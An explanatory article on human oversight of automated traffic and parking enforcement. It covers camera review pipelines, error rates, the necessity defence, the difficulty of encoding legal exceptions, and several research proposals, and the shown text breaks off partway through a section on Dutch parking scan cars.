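# Human oversight of algorithmic decisions in automated law enforcement

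## What is automated law enforcement, and where can a human step in?

Automated law enforcement is the use of sensors and software to carry out some or all of the steps from detecting an offence to imposing a penalty. The speed camera is the most familiar example. Newer systems photograph drivers through the windscreen to look for phones and unfastened seatbelts, read the number plates of parked cars, or compare the faces of passers-by with a police list. These systems handle far more cases than officers on the street could, and people do very little work on each one. This saves work in ordinary cases, but it becomes a problem when someone broke the rule for a good reason, such as speeding to get a dying passenger to hospital, or when the police have to show that an intrusion, such as scanning a crowd's faces, was necessary.

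Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, define automated law enforcement as a process that starts with input from unattended sensors. An algorithm then determines that a crime has happened or is about to happen, and the system responds, if only by warning the person or informing an agency. They divide the work into surveillance, analysis and action, any of which a government can automate without the others. They also argue for deliberately keeping some inefficiency in the process. Some lawyers use the term more broadly. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* also covers software that predicts who will offend and software that sorts evidence for investigators. People still conduct the investigations that use these tools, whereas a camera programme can run from sensor to fine with almost no human involvement.

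### One speeding case, from sensor to objection

Suppose the driver on the way to hospital passes a fixed camera at 78 km/h where the limit is 60. Radar or sensors in the road measure the speed, and the camera takes a photograph. Software reads the number plate and looks up the registered owner, who may not be the driver. It then compares the measured speed with the limit in force at that place and time, allowing for any tolerance the authority has set. The system's output, such as "this car, 78 in a 60 zone, 14:05", is a *detection*, meaning that an offence appears to have occurred but nobody has yet decided on a penalty.

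The fourth step is the decision on a penalty, which in England the police make. *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly* explains that National Highways, the government company responsible for motorways and major A-roads, supplies the equipment and sends the data to the police, who examine the evidence and choose what to do. They have a real choice. Bodyshop Magazine's *Speeding offences up nine per cent in a year* reports that 51% of driving offences in the 2024 police figures led to retraining and 37% to a fixed penalty notice. Then a notice goes out by post, and finally the owner pays, names another driver, or objects to the agency or in court.

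Every step before the objection can run without a person. Hartzog and colleagues describe a red-light camera that triggers when a car enters the junction on red, often after a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Software uses the plate to look up the owner's address, and a machine prints and mails the ticket. An official may give the case a cursory look.

### Four systems compared

| Step | Fixed speed camera | Phone and seatbelt camera | Parking scan car | Live facial recognition |
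|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, from a moving car | Automatic |
| Identifying | Software reads the plate | Software reads the plate | Software reads the plate | Software compares the face with a watchlist |
| Matching facts to the rule | Software compares speed with limit | AI flags an image, people check it | Software checks payments and permits | No offence to match; police chose the list beforehand |
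| Deciding | Police or software, depending on the place | Police or another authorised officer | Officer or software, depending on the city | Officer on the street |
| Sending the notice | Largely automatic | Largely automatic | Largely automatic | No notice; an officer approaches the person |
| Hearing an objection | Agency staff or a court | Agency staff or a court | Agency staff or a court | Officer on the spot, later a complaint or court |

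Parking scan cars, which Dutch cities use, check the simplest rule, which is whether the database holds a payment or permit for a plate. Phone and seatbelt violations are harder to detect because the software must interpret a picture of a person's hands or chest. The cameras that detect them therefore have the most elaborate *human review*, in which a person checks a detection before a penalty is issued.

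For example, *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2026) traces an image through the whole process in Victoria, Australia. AI scans a picture of every passing vehicle and deletes those in which it finds no offence. A staff member at the contractor, Jenoptik, then checks the rest. A team leader confirms that the camera session was valid, for instance that the camera was in the right place. Two more staff then review the image independently and must agree, with a team leader settling disagreements. Images that pass these checks, and those on which the contractor's staff remain unsure, go to Victoria Police, who make the final decision. South Australia's process is shorter, with one human adjudicator followed by a police adjudication officer (Think Road Safety, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

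Out of every 1,000 vehicles that the Victorian cameras photographed, the AI passed 147 images to human review, the reviewers passed 7 to the police, and the police fined 6. In Queensland in 2024, the AI made 208.4 million assessments, the outside vendor's staff reviewed 2.7 million of them, the state revenue office reviewed 137,000, and 114,000 fines followed, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). The two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable, since Queensland may assess one photograph more than once. Still, in both states people rejected nearly everything the AI flagged, and only about 4 in every 100 flags ended in a fine.

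This is some evidence against *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, at least at the first stage. For example, a reviewer with this bias might approve a blurred image because the software has marked it "phone". The evidence is less clear at the last stage, where Victoria Police issued fines in about six of every seven cases that reached them, and Queensland's revenue office did so in 83%. These totals could mean that the earlier checks had removed the bad cases, or that the final reviewers trusted the earlier reviewers too much.

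In live facial recognition, a camera compares passing faces with a watchlist of wanted people and others of interest to the police, and alerts officers nearby. London's Metropolitan Police state in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that trained officers review every alert and decide what action, if any, to take. They do this on the street within moments, with the person in front of them. One advantage they have over a desk reviewer is that they can ask the person a question.

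### How much of this there is

The Victorian phone and seatbelt programme photographed 31.4 million vehicles between July 2023 and September 2025 and produced 188,493 fines. It is a small part of the state's camera enforcement. According to the Premier of Victoria's *More Victorian Drivers Doing The Right Thing* (2026), the state's road safety cameras together recorded 322,762 offences in April to June 2025 alone, over 251,000 of them for speeding.

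New South Wales aimed to check each registered vehicle at least 20 times a year on average. *Traffic infringements now under greater watch*, in the Narrandera Argus, quotes the state's transport secretary as saying that about one in 1,200 vehicles checked in 2025 had a driver illegally using a phone, and one in just under 1,300 had someone breaking the seatbelt laws. The Road Safety Commission's *Caught in a flash 2026* records that Western Australia began applying fines and demerit points from its safety cameras on 8 October 2025.

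Bodyshop Magazine reports 2,536,194 detected speeding offences in England and Wales in 2024, the most since comparable records began in 2011. The full caseload was larger, because the official source, the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2026), excludes the Metropolitan Police and 490,272 cancelled cases from its headline count. Cameras caught 98% of the speeding offences recorded in 2023, according to Autocar's *Speeding offences in England and Wales hit all-time high* (2024).

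### Two kinds of error

A system can get the facts wrong. When the Victorian auditors asked about unclear images, Jenoptik supplied a picture of a wallet that a viewer could mistake for a phone. Avinash Singh, a traffic lawyer quoted by the Australian motoring site WhichCar, says he has seen cameras flag wallets, glasses cases and battery packs. His remarks show that such cases reach lawyers but give little indication of how common they are, since he defends drivers and gives no count.

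A system can also record an offence correctly but miss the reason for it. The hospital driver really was doing 78, so a better camera or algorithm would give the same reading. The passenger's condition and the lack of any quicker safe help are *exceptional circumstances*, facts that make a penalty wrong or too harsh even though the driver broke the rule. An officer at the roadside could have looked into the back seat and let the car go, using *discretion*, an official's lawful power not to enforce, or to enforce more leniently, in a particular case. Police formally keep this power in camera enforcement. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office describes them as exercising "prosecutorial discretion" over whether to issue a fine, but they base that decision on a photograph.

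Error statistics mostly concern facts, and even for facts, two rates are easy to confuse. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that the system flags or penalises. The *false discovery rate* is the share of penalties that are wrong. Suppose a camera checks 1,001,000 drivers, of whom 1,000 are breaking the rule. It catches all 1,000 and wrongly fines 0.1% of the million innocent drivers, which is another 1,000 people. The false positive rate is 0.1%, but half the fines are wrong, so the false discovery rate is 50%. This gap widens as the offence becomes rarer, and phone use is rare, at one user in 1,200 vehicles.

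The Metropolitan Police's figures show how much the share of scanned faces that trigger a false alert can differ from the share of alerts that are false. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer (2025)* reported 10 false alerts from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%. Over the same year, the deployments led to 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a correct alert, false alerts made up at most about 1% of all alerts. That upper bound is still low, but it is about 3,000 times the published rate, and the share of alerts that are false is what matters to an officer deciding whether to believe one. The police did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. An overall rate also doesn't show which groups the errors affect. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten were from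 black ethnic backgrounds. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Neither rate includes missed reasons unless whoever compiles it decides to count them. If a decision counts as wrong only when the speed or the object was wrong, the hospital driver's fine is recorded as a success.

### Four points at which a person can intervene

Humans can first step in when the rule and its settings are written. Legislators fix the speed limit and its exemptions, and officials and engineers choose the tolerance, the red-light grace period and how certain the AI must be before it flags an image. In facial recognition, the main setting is the match threshold, the similarity score above which the system raises an alert. The Metropolitan Police use at least 0.6 and typically 0.64. A higher threshold means fewer false alerts but more missed suspects. Changing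 a rule or setting corrects thousands of cases at once, before anyone receives a fine, but it only helps with situations that somebody foresaw and the system can recognise. For example, ambulances are easy to exempt using a list of number plates, but exempting private cars on the way to an emergency ward requires facts that the camera does not have.

Review before the penalty is good at catching misread plates, invalid camera sessions and wallets mistaken for phones. The Victorian contractor's staff may reject any image they are unsure about, and Jenoptik uses the police's decisions on doubtful images to improve its procedures. Reviewers cannot take account of anything outside the file. The photograph of the hospital driver looks like that of any other speeding driver, so a second independent reviewer would approve it for the same reason as the first. Reviewers also do not normally see the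 images that the AI discarded, so they are poorly placed to notice offences it misses.

An objection is the first chance for drivers to give their own account, such as an emergency, a cloned number plate or a different driver. This depends on them knowing that they have a case and thinking it worth the trouble. Singh told WhichCar that to dispute an AI camera fine in Australia, the driver must elect to go to court, where the prosecution has to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. The Victorian auditors saw a useful side effect in Victoria Police carrying the cost and risk of these proceedings, because it gives the police a reason to decide accurately at the start. That incentive weakens if few people contest their fines. An objection also ordinarily settles only one case and leaves identical ones unchanged.

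A challenge to a single penalty can sometimes expose a wider fault. In 2025 a challenge to one speeding offence on the M5 motorway led National Highways to examine how its cameras interacted with variable speed signs. Lightwood reported the findings that December in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a ministerial statement to Parliament. On rare occasions, a delay between the two systems meant that drivers had too little time to react to a new limit, or that the camera recorded them as speeding when the limit had already changed. This had happened about 2,650 times since 2021, among roughly 6 million activations. In such a case the speed reading could be correct but the limit applied to it wrong, and a reviewer looking at the car and the recorded speed would have had little chance of noticing. Not every faulty activation led to enforcement. The government promised refunds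 and the removal of penalty points, and police chiefs told the affected forces to cancel prosecutions in progress, including those the fault had not affected. Tens of thousands of speed awareness courses were cancelled too.

That second stage was an audit of the whole system, the fourth point of intervention. Auditors can compare logs, test samples and find faults that no individual case reveals. But they arrive late, in this instance after four years, and they depend on the records. Victoria's justice department measures its contractor, Jenoptik, against 21 performance indicators, but for some it relied on Jenoptik's data without verifying it. Under privacy rules, the department and Jenoptik have 24 hours to delete images that the AI rejects, or six months if they need them for monitoring, so anyone checking what the AI missed must collect a sample quickly. The department kept some images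 too long while checking the AI's accuracy.

The design of an audit also determines which errors it can find. Queensland's transport department checks every week that the AI's results agree with human assessments of the images, which is a sensible way to test whether the software can tell a phone from a wallet. But this check can't show whether a driver had a good reason for the offence, because the software and the reviewer look at the same image. If drivers speeding to hospital paid their fines without objecting, their cases would be recorded as ordinary speeding. The Queensland Audit Office found that the department had not completed a full ethical risk assessment, even though its list of risks for the programme included an inadequate "human in the loop" to ensure fair decisions.

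## When is breaking a rule excusable, and can the exceptions be programmed?

A driver who breaks a speed limit for a good reason can escape some or all of the penalty in four ways. Legislators may have exempted the vehicle in advance. A court may accept a *necessity defence*, the claim that breaking the rule was the only reasonable way to avert a greater harm. An official may use discretion and drop the matter, or a court may convict the driver but impose a lighter penalty than usual. Software can apply most exemptions well, but the other three routes depend on facts that roadside sensors don't supply and on comparisons that the law leaves to judgement.

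### Who decides, and who has to prove what

Legislators write exemptions in advance. In Britain, section 87 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 lifts speed limits for vehicles on fire, ambulance or police duty if keeping to the limit would be likely to hinder that duty. In an English magistrates' court, the driver has to prove it is more likely than not that the exemption applies. A list of exempt number plates can't settle every case, because an ambulance driver speeding back to the depot for lunch would be in a listed vehicle but have no need to speed.

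Courts decide on necessity, although a prosecutor who expects to lose may drop the case earlier. In England, the driver has to produce some evidence of an emergency, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. In Germany, the authority that issues the fine considers the point first. If the driver objects, a local court investigates the facts itself and gives the driver the benefit of any remaining doubt. On paper, then, an English driver rushing a friend to hospital is better placed than the ambulance driver, who has to prove the exemption. In practice the friend's driver still has to start the argument. (The police face a necessity test of their own when they intrude on people's privacy, and there they have to do the justifying.)

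When the police or prosecutors have discretion over whether to pursue a case, nobody has to prove anything. The driver can ask for leniency but has no right to it. Section 47 of the German Act on Regulatory Offences, for instance, leaves prosecution to the authority's dutiful discretion.

Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023), a Spanish team of computer scientists and lawyers, distinguish discretion from necessity, though both call for judgement. An official with discretion chooses among lawful options. A judge may check the procedure, the facts and the purpose, but may not replace the official's choice with another. They contrast discretion with legal concepts that the law leaves open until a case arises, such as *force majeure*, an abnormal and unforeseeable event whose consequences no amount of care could have avoided. Judges can review whether officials applied such a concept correctly.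 They can review necessity in the same way, and a driver who meets the test has a right to an acquittal.

Mitigation comes after a finding of guilt. An English court can decline to put penalty points on a licence for "special reasons", which the driver must prove on the balance of probabilities. The reasons must concern the offence, so a medical emergency can qualify but needing the car for work doesn't. A fixed penalty carries a standard amount and standard points, so a driver who wants less generally has to reject it and go to court.

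### Three versions of the necessity test

The broadest version of the necessity defence is section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. It has force only where a state adopts it. The defendant must have believed that the act was necessary to avoid a harm to themselves or someone else, and that harm must be greater than the one the broken law aims to prevent. The defence fails if another provision deals with the situation, or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude the defence. Someone who carelessly caused or misjudged the emergency cannot use the defence for an offence that requires only carelessness.

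Section 16 of the German Act on Regulatory Offences applies directly to speeding fines. An act committed to avert a present danger to life, limb, liberty, honour, property or another legally protected interest is not unlawful if it meets three conditions. The person must have had no other way to avert the danger, the interest they protected must substantially outweigh the one they harmed, and the act must be an appropriate means of averting the danger.

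English judges developed their version, "duress of circumstances", largely in driving cases. In *R v Conway* (1988), two men approached Conway's parked car. His passenger, whom gunmen had recently targeted, shouted at him to go, so he drove off recklessly. The men turned out to be plain-clothes police officers. In *R v Martin* (1988), a disqualified driver drove his stepson to work because his wife was threatening to kill herself if he refused. The Court of Appeal quashed both convictions because the trial judges had not let the juries consider the defence, but it did not decide whether either man was justified.

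Under *Martin*, a jury must decide whether the driver acted as he did because what he reasonably believed about the situation gave him good cause to fear death or serious injury, and whether a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing his characteristics, would have responded in the same way. The response must also have been reasonable and proportionate. The case matters for speeding because it concerned driving while disqualified, and neither offence requires proof of a guilty mind.

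The three tests would treat some drivers differently. Someone who speeds home because a burst pipe is flooding the house could at least raise a defence under the German section or the American code, since both cover property. An English court would reject that defence because nobody was at risk of death or serious injury.

### The hospital drive, element by element

Suppose the hospital driver from the earlier example is going faster, and a fixed camera records her at 92 km/h in a 60 km/h zone. Her passenger is in anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction that can close the airway and kill within minutes. The hospital is 12 km away, and the emergency operator has told her that an ambulance is 25 minutes away.

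The passenger is clearly in danger of dying soon, which satisfies all three versions of the test, but the camera records nothing about that danger.

Next, she must have had no lesser means of averting it. The drive takes 12 minutes at 60 km/h and about 7 minutes 50 seconds at 92. The ambulance delay is a good reason to drive to the hospital, but the speeding has to be justified by the 4 minutes 10 seconds or so that it saves. A court would also ask whether he had an adrenaline injector in his bag, whether there was a clinic two streets away, and whether the ambulance crew could have met the car halfway. If he had an injector and nobody thought to use it, her defence becomes much weaker.

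Proportion means comparing the danger to the passenger with the danger to everyone else. A car at 92 km/h has about 2.35 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 60 km/h, because energy rises with the square of speed. How much risk this creates depends heavily on the road. It may be small on an empty dual carriageway at 3 a.m., but outside a school as children leave, it could easily outweigh the four minutes saved. The camera helps in judging the risk because it records the speed, time, place and anyone in the picture, but it covers only one spot on a 12 km journey.

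Finally, the driver's belief matters. Suppose the doctors find that the passenger was having a panic attack. In England she can still rely on the defence if her belief was reasonable. Under the Model Penal Code an honest belief is enough to begin with, but she can lose the defence if she formed it carelessly. German lawyers usually treat such a mistake as removing intent, but a careless driver can still be fined for negligence. The English test also requires that the fear actually caused the speeding, which would be harder to show if the same camera regularly caught her driving at 90.

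| Fact | What it bears on | In the camera's file? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 km/h in a 60 zone | The offence, and proportion | Yes |
| Time and place | Proportion | Yes |
| Other people on the road | Proportion | Partly, at one spot |
| The passenger's condition | Danger | No |
| Ambulance 25 minutes away | Lesser means | No, but the emergency service logs calls |
| An injector or a nearer clinic | Lesser means | No |
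| What the driver knew and feared | Belief | No |

A court could well acquit her on these facts if no obvious alternative comes to light. Some of the missing facts are in other people's records. The emergency call and the passenger's arrival at hospital both have timestamps, which an authority could in principle check automatically once she objects. Those checks would settle the danger and the delay, but not the injector, the comparison of risks or her state of mind.

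### Why the test resists coding

Lawyers distinguish between a *rule*, which fixes the answer in advance (60 km/h), and a *standard*, which leaves it to judgement in each case (a reasonable speed). *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives* (Eliot, 2020) quotes the legal scholars Casey and Niblett, who explain that lawmakers give a rule its full content before anyone acts, whereas a judge gives a standard its exact content afterwards, by applying it to what someone did. Rules are easier to follow and to program. Standards can cover situations that lawmakers never thought of, but they leave some uncertainty about what a particular judge will find reasonable.

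Most laws mix rules and standards. Surden's *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* starts from the observation that legal outcomes are more determinate in some contexts than in others. A speed limit, for example, is a rule, and *Inside Baseball* (2026) takes it as a paradigm of a rule with a clear threshold. But the necessity defence to speeding is a standard, so a program can determine whether a driver exceeded 60 and still be far from determining whether she should be fined.

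Arias and colleagues describe a scheme by Schild and Zeleznikow that sorts legal decisions by whether the list of relevant issues is complete, whether the law fixes how the issues combine, and whether the answer is yes or no or a matter of degree. Simple rules are enough for taking away a licence because of a blood-alcohol reading, since the list is complete, the combination is fixed and the answer is yes or no. Whether someone drove dangerously is also a yes-or-no question, but the list of issues is open. Necessity looks harder still, because the list is open and the law doesn't fix how to weigh the issues, which puts it in the same class as decisions on refugee claims. Mitigation is also a matter of degree.

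A program can compare the harms if it is given the size of each risk, but nobody at the roadside knows those figures. Suppose that saving four minutes cuts the passenger's risk of dying by 2 percentage points, and that driving at 92 adds a 1 in 100,000 risk of killing someone else. With these hypothetical figures, any program can calculate that the reduction in risk is 2,000 times the increase. Even with the real figures, someone would still have to decide what counts as "substantially" outweighing, and whether a risk that the driver imposes on strangers should count for more than the one her passenger already faces.

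The requirement of no lesser means raises a different difficulty, because it concerns events that never happened. A camera can record that the car did 92, but somebody has to use medical knowledge, traffic conditions and what the driver knew at the time to work out what would have happened at 70, or if she had waited for the ambulance. More sensors would help only a little, for instance by showing whether the road was clear.

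There is no complete list of emergencies. Legislators could add anaphylaxis, childbirth and strokes, which would be worth doing if such cases are common. They would probably not have added a passenger hunted by gunmen (*Conway*) or a wife threatening suicide (*Martin*). Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, told the technology news site Ars Technica that automated enforcement has to be complete before it starts, and so "you have to be able to predict different circumstances". Large language models don't need such a list because they can read a driver's own account, but how well they judge it would need testing.

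One option is to make the program itself the law, so that it could no longer misapply the law. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) discusses this idea for the rules on tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' working hours. It mainly argues that unclear regulations already leave programmers to decide what is legal, which is a fair complaint. But it also points out a serious drawback, which is that any plea would then have to challenge the law itself. The hospital driver could no longer argue that the limit should not apply to her that night, only that the limit is bad law, which it probably isn't.

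### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

So far the speed limit itself has seemed easy to program. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, presented at the We Robot conference at Stanford in April 2013. Three of them taught at West Point, the US military academy, and their programmers were third-year computer science students there.

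Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, each working alone, wrote programs to count speeding violations and issue mock tickets, using speeds recorded by a sensor in a car during an hour-long commute. The programmers also received a dataset of speed limits along the route, which the researchers had built by hand to be realistic, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks to write their programs.

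The researchers divided the programmers into three groups. One had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. The third worked from a written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed and the researchers explained aloud.

For the same drive, programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Suppose the sensor takes one reading a second, and the car twice spends five minutes at 3 mph over the limit. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets, one that treats each stretch as an offence issues two, and one with a 5 mph tolerance issues none. All three have read the speed correctly and compared it with the right limit.

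An officer with a speed gun never faces the problem of the 600 tickets, because the gun gives one reading of one car. With continuous data, someone must decide where one offence ends and the next begins, and whether speeding for longer is worse. Some of the programs would have ticketed even a careful driver. Practical Ethics mentions that hills pushed the car over the limit with its cruise control set to exactly that limit.

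Part of the spread arose because the researchers gave the groups different instructions, so the range from none to every reading doesn't show how much programmers would disagree given the same instructions. The participants were also students with no legal training, and the experiment covered only one commute. Still, they had exact figures for both the speed and the limit and no emergencies to deal with, so their disagreement arose before they considered any exceptions.

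The researchers asked the students afterwards whether they would want to drive on roads that their own programs policed. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all but one said no, and she would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

Shay and her colleagues sensibly recommended written specifications, rigorous testing, code that outsiders can examine, and a body to set standards for such systems. Other evidence supports this. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites work by Witt and colleagues in which legally trained people who encoded the Australian Copyright Act produced different versions unless they first agreed on the key terms. But a specification moves the choice to whoever writes it. If it treats each continuous stretch as one offence, its author has decided that the driver gets two tickets instead of 600, which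 seems like a decision for a legislature or at least a senior official.

The same thing happens outside traffic law. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) takes every reading of Italy's electoral law that a programmer could defend, applies each to the complete data from the 2022 general election, and finds that the choice of reading changes who wins certain seats. Writing laws in a more formal language only partly helps. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) gives examples from European traffic regulations in which numerical rules have odd mathematical consequences. Lawmakers could have missed some of these even if they had written the rules in pseudo-code, which is partway between prose and a program.

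Computers still handle much of the law well. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* also reports that Mlang, a tool that turns the French tax administration's rules into a working program, passed all 476 usable tests that lawyers had written for 2018. A taxpayer's return contains most of the facts that the rules need, and the lawyers could write down the right answer to each test before running the program. Merigoux writes in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* that the programmer must capture both the letter and the intent of the law. The two are closer for a tax table than for a speed limit, because legislators passed the speed limit expecting some leniency, as Hartzog and colleagues argue about many laws from before automation.

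### s(LAW): automate the conditions, lay out the choices

Arias and colleagues take a more modest approach. Their system, s(LAW), automates the parts of a procedure that the law fixes and presents the remaining options to an official, with reasons. They built it on answer set programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions, called models, that are consistent with them. Ordinary logic programs give one answer, but answer set programs can give several, which is useful when the law allows more than one outcome.

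Older programs of this type tended to skip the vague parts. Robert Kowalski, who helped turn the British Nationality Act into a logic program in 1986, has said that he and his colleagues bypassed phrases such as "without undue delay". s(LAW) has patterns for several kinds of vagueness. It normally treats an exception as absent unless there is evidence for it. For an open concept such as force majeure, it generates one model in which the concept applies and another in which there is no evidence for it. It does the same for missing information, such as a certificate whose validity is unknown. Where the law allows discretion, it generates a model for each lawful choice and rules out the unlawful ones.

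The team tested it on the award of secondary school places in the Madrid region, using six example pupils. Pupil 1 meets the requirements and gets a place. Pupil 2 doesn't get one because the bilingual section requires an English certificate, which this pupil lacks. Pupil 3 lives outside the school's district and has no sibling there, so he gets a place only if force majeure, such as a storm that closed another school, allows moves between districts. When the user tells the program to exclude force majeure, it finds no model in which he gets a place. Pupil 4's papers are incomplete, and he gets a place if the missing ones turn out to be in order.

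The last two pupils show how the program handles schools' discretion to add their own criteria. Pupil 5 is admitted under a criterion that favours foreign pupils, which the program accepts as promoting diversity. Pupil 6 relies on a criterion that favours a particular ethnic group, and the program rejects it as racial discrimination. In every case the program prints a chain of reasons in fairly plain language, including any assumption it had to make.

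This is an improvement on a program that assumes, without showing it, that nothing unusual happened. Applied to the hospital drive, it could produce two results side by side, a fine if there was no emergency and no fine if the necessity defence holds. An official would see that the fine depends on assuming there was no emergency. If the driver then sent the hospital record, the official could enter it as evidence and see which conditions were still unresolved.

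s(LAW) can mark force majeure as uncertain, but it cannot work out whether a storm was bad enough to qualify. It leaves that crucial question to the official. The school example is also easier than necessity, since the s(LAW) paper classes it as a problem with a complete list of issues. Using the approach for cameras raises a practical difficulty that the Madrid example doesn't. A camera can almost never rule out an emergency, so almost every speeding case would come back with both results. An official with 100,000 such cases would be no better able to tell which to review, unless drivers or other records supplied evidence that picked some out.

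The six pupils' cases show what the language can express, but they provide little evidence of how officials would use the output or whether officials would look beyond the first option on the screen.

### A speed limit for every driver

Another proposal would eliminate the exception by making the rule more detailed. Casey and Niblett call the result a *micro-directive*, a precise instruction that a machine works out for one person in one situation and delivers before they act. In their example, which Eliot quotes, the legislature states only a goal, such as the best balance of safety and travel time, and machines turn it into a vast catalogue of specific rules. A driver with twelve years' experience might see a limit of 51.2 mph on her dashboard on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m., and that limit would change as soon as conditions did.

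Its attraction is that the driver would know exactly what to do, as with a rule, and the instruction would fit her circumstances, as with a standard. McGinnis and Wasick, whom Eliot also quotes, point out that simpler laws of this kind already work. In 1981, for instance, the US Congress tied income tax brackets to inflation, so legislators no longer had to keep adjusting them. Variable speed limits on motorways are a traffic example, but they can cause errors that fixed limits don't, as in the M5 fault, when cameras and signs fell out of sync.

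For the hospital drive, a micro-directive would set the driver's speed limit during the trip instead of leaving a court to judge her speed afterwards. She would tell the car about her passenger, and the system might set a limit of 85 on the dual carriageway and 60 past the school. If the system knew enough to set the right limits, this would be better than a trial months later, both for her and for the people on the pavement.

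The system would need information about the passenger's condition, though, and only the driver can supply it quickly. If her word is enough, anyone late for work can claim an allergic passenger. If it isn't, the system has to check a medical claim in seconds. Adjusting tax brackets for inflation avoids this problem because the figure comes from a statistics office, which gains nothing from changing it. Checks after the journey would deter some false claims, but somebody would then have to judge the emergency, as a court does now.

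Someone also still has to weigh the harms, because a goal like "balance safety and travel time" doesn't specify how to weigh a passenger's chance of survival against a pedestrian's. In a system like this, that choice would apply to millions of journeys. Casey and Niblett accept that human lawmakers must still choose the broad objectives, but their claim that the catalogue would cover every possible scenario seems far too strong. A catalogue of weather, traffic and driving experience can have billions of entries and still lack one for a passenger being hunted by gunmen.

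Micro-directives are a forecast of where law might go, and the papers behind them offer arguments rather than trials. Eliot expects the directives to be brittle in places and proposes remedies. Casey and Niblett warn of a worse version, in which lawmakers turn the directives into physical restraints. A car that *could not* exceed 60 would prevent a great deal of speeding, but it would also hold the hospital driver to a 12-minute journey, even if a court would have excused driving faster.

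### An agent that crosses the line when it hears a siren

The most recent attempt concerns a machine that must itself obey traffic law. Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, simulate a self-driving car in the left lane with an emergency vehicle behind it. The car may cross the centre line if it is dashed but not if it is solid. A siren signals that the car should get out of the way even if the line is solid.

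They use active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats choosing an action as a form of prediction. The agent scores each plan π by its expected free energy:

G(π) = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the gap between the outcomes that the agent predicts under the plan and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would remain even if it knew the true state of the world. Plans with a lower G become more probable. The paper adds preferences that depend on the legal context. The agent mildly prefers to reach the right lane in normal conditions and prefers it much more strongly in an emergency. In both, it strongly prefers that other drivers not honk at it, which they do only if it crosses a full line.

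The agent can't directly observe whether there is an emergency, so it has to infer this from the siren. It starts by assigning an emergency a probability of 12.5%. The siren sounds 87.5% of the time in an emergency and 12.5% of the time otherwise. On these numbers alone, Bayes' rule puts the probability of an emergency at 50% after one siren and 87.5% after a second. The exception therefore gains weight gradually as evidence accumulates.

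The experiment had seven conditions of ten steps each. With a full line and no emergency, the car moved up to the decision point and stayed in its lane. With a full line and a siren, it crossed despite the honking. With a dashed line, it crossed with or without a siren. In the three mixed conditions, the line began full and later became dashed. The car waited for the dashes when there was no siren, crossed the full line quickly when there was one, and held back slightly longer when the siren started partway through. Its confidence in its plan stayed low when there was no siren and jumped when the siren made clear which rule applied.

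A program can represent two conflicting rules and let one override the other when the situation changes, without anyone writing a separate instruction for each combination. This is useful for a self-driving car, but it is weak evidence about excuses because the designers chose the preferences by hand to produce this behaviour, as they acknowledge. They also acknowledge that someone has to build the model for one specific task and that it doesn't learn from experience, although they think a later version could learn its settings from how people drive.

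The exception in the simulation is closer to an exemption than to necessity. The designers knew in advance that sirens matter, gave the agent a fairly reliable siren signal, and decided how much it should count. The agent doesn't compare the harm to a patient with the risk to other road users, because honking is the only bad outcome in the simulation. Its confidence level wouldn't reveal other kinds of emergency either. If its own passenger went into anaphylactic shock, the model would receive the same inputs as on an ordinary drive, so the car would wait behind the full line with the same low confidence.

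## What do camera systems miss, and do appeals put it right?

Paid parking is about the easiest rule for a camera to enforce, yet Dutch municipalities cancel hundreds of thousands of parking fines a year after drivers object. *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026) gives the most detailed account of why. It was published by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates the country's supervision of algorithms. The authority estimates that at least 40 municipalities now use scan cars, which make 250 to 375 million scans a year. These lead to 3 to 5 million fines worth €250 to €375 million, and the authority believes that more than 10% of the fines are wrongful.

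At the end of 2024 the authority sent questions to ten municipalities. Nine used scan cars and answered, including two of the country's four biggest cities. The tenth had no scan car. The authority also spoke to suppliers, parking companies, ombudsmen and an interest group. It was not checking whether anyone had broken the law, and it does not name the nine. Most of its information about daily practice therefore comes from municipalities and their contractors describing themselves to a regulator, which if anything probably makes the picture too favourable.

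### From the scan to the fine

A Dutch parking fine is technically a tax assessment. It consists of the unpaid parking tax plus a collection charge, which national rules cap at €78.80. Municipalities may not collect more from these charges than they spend on enforcement. Their stated aim is to raise the share of drivers who pay, and a scan car helps because it checks many vehicles, about 1,200 an hour according to one supplier.

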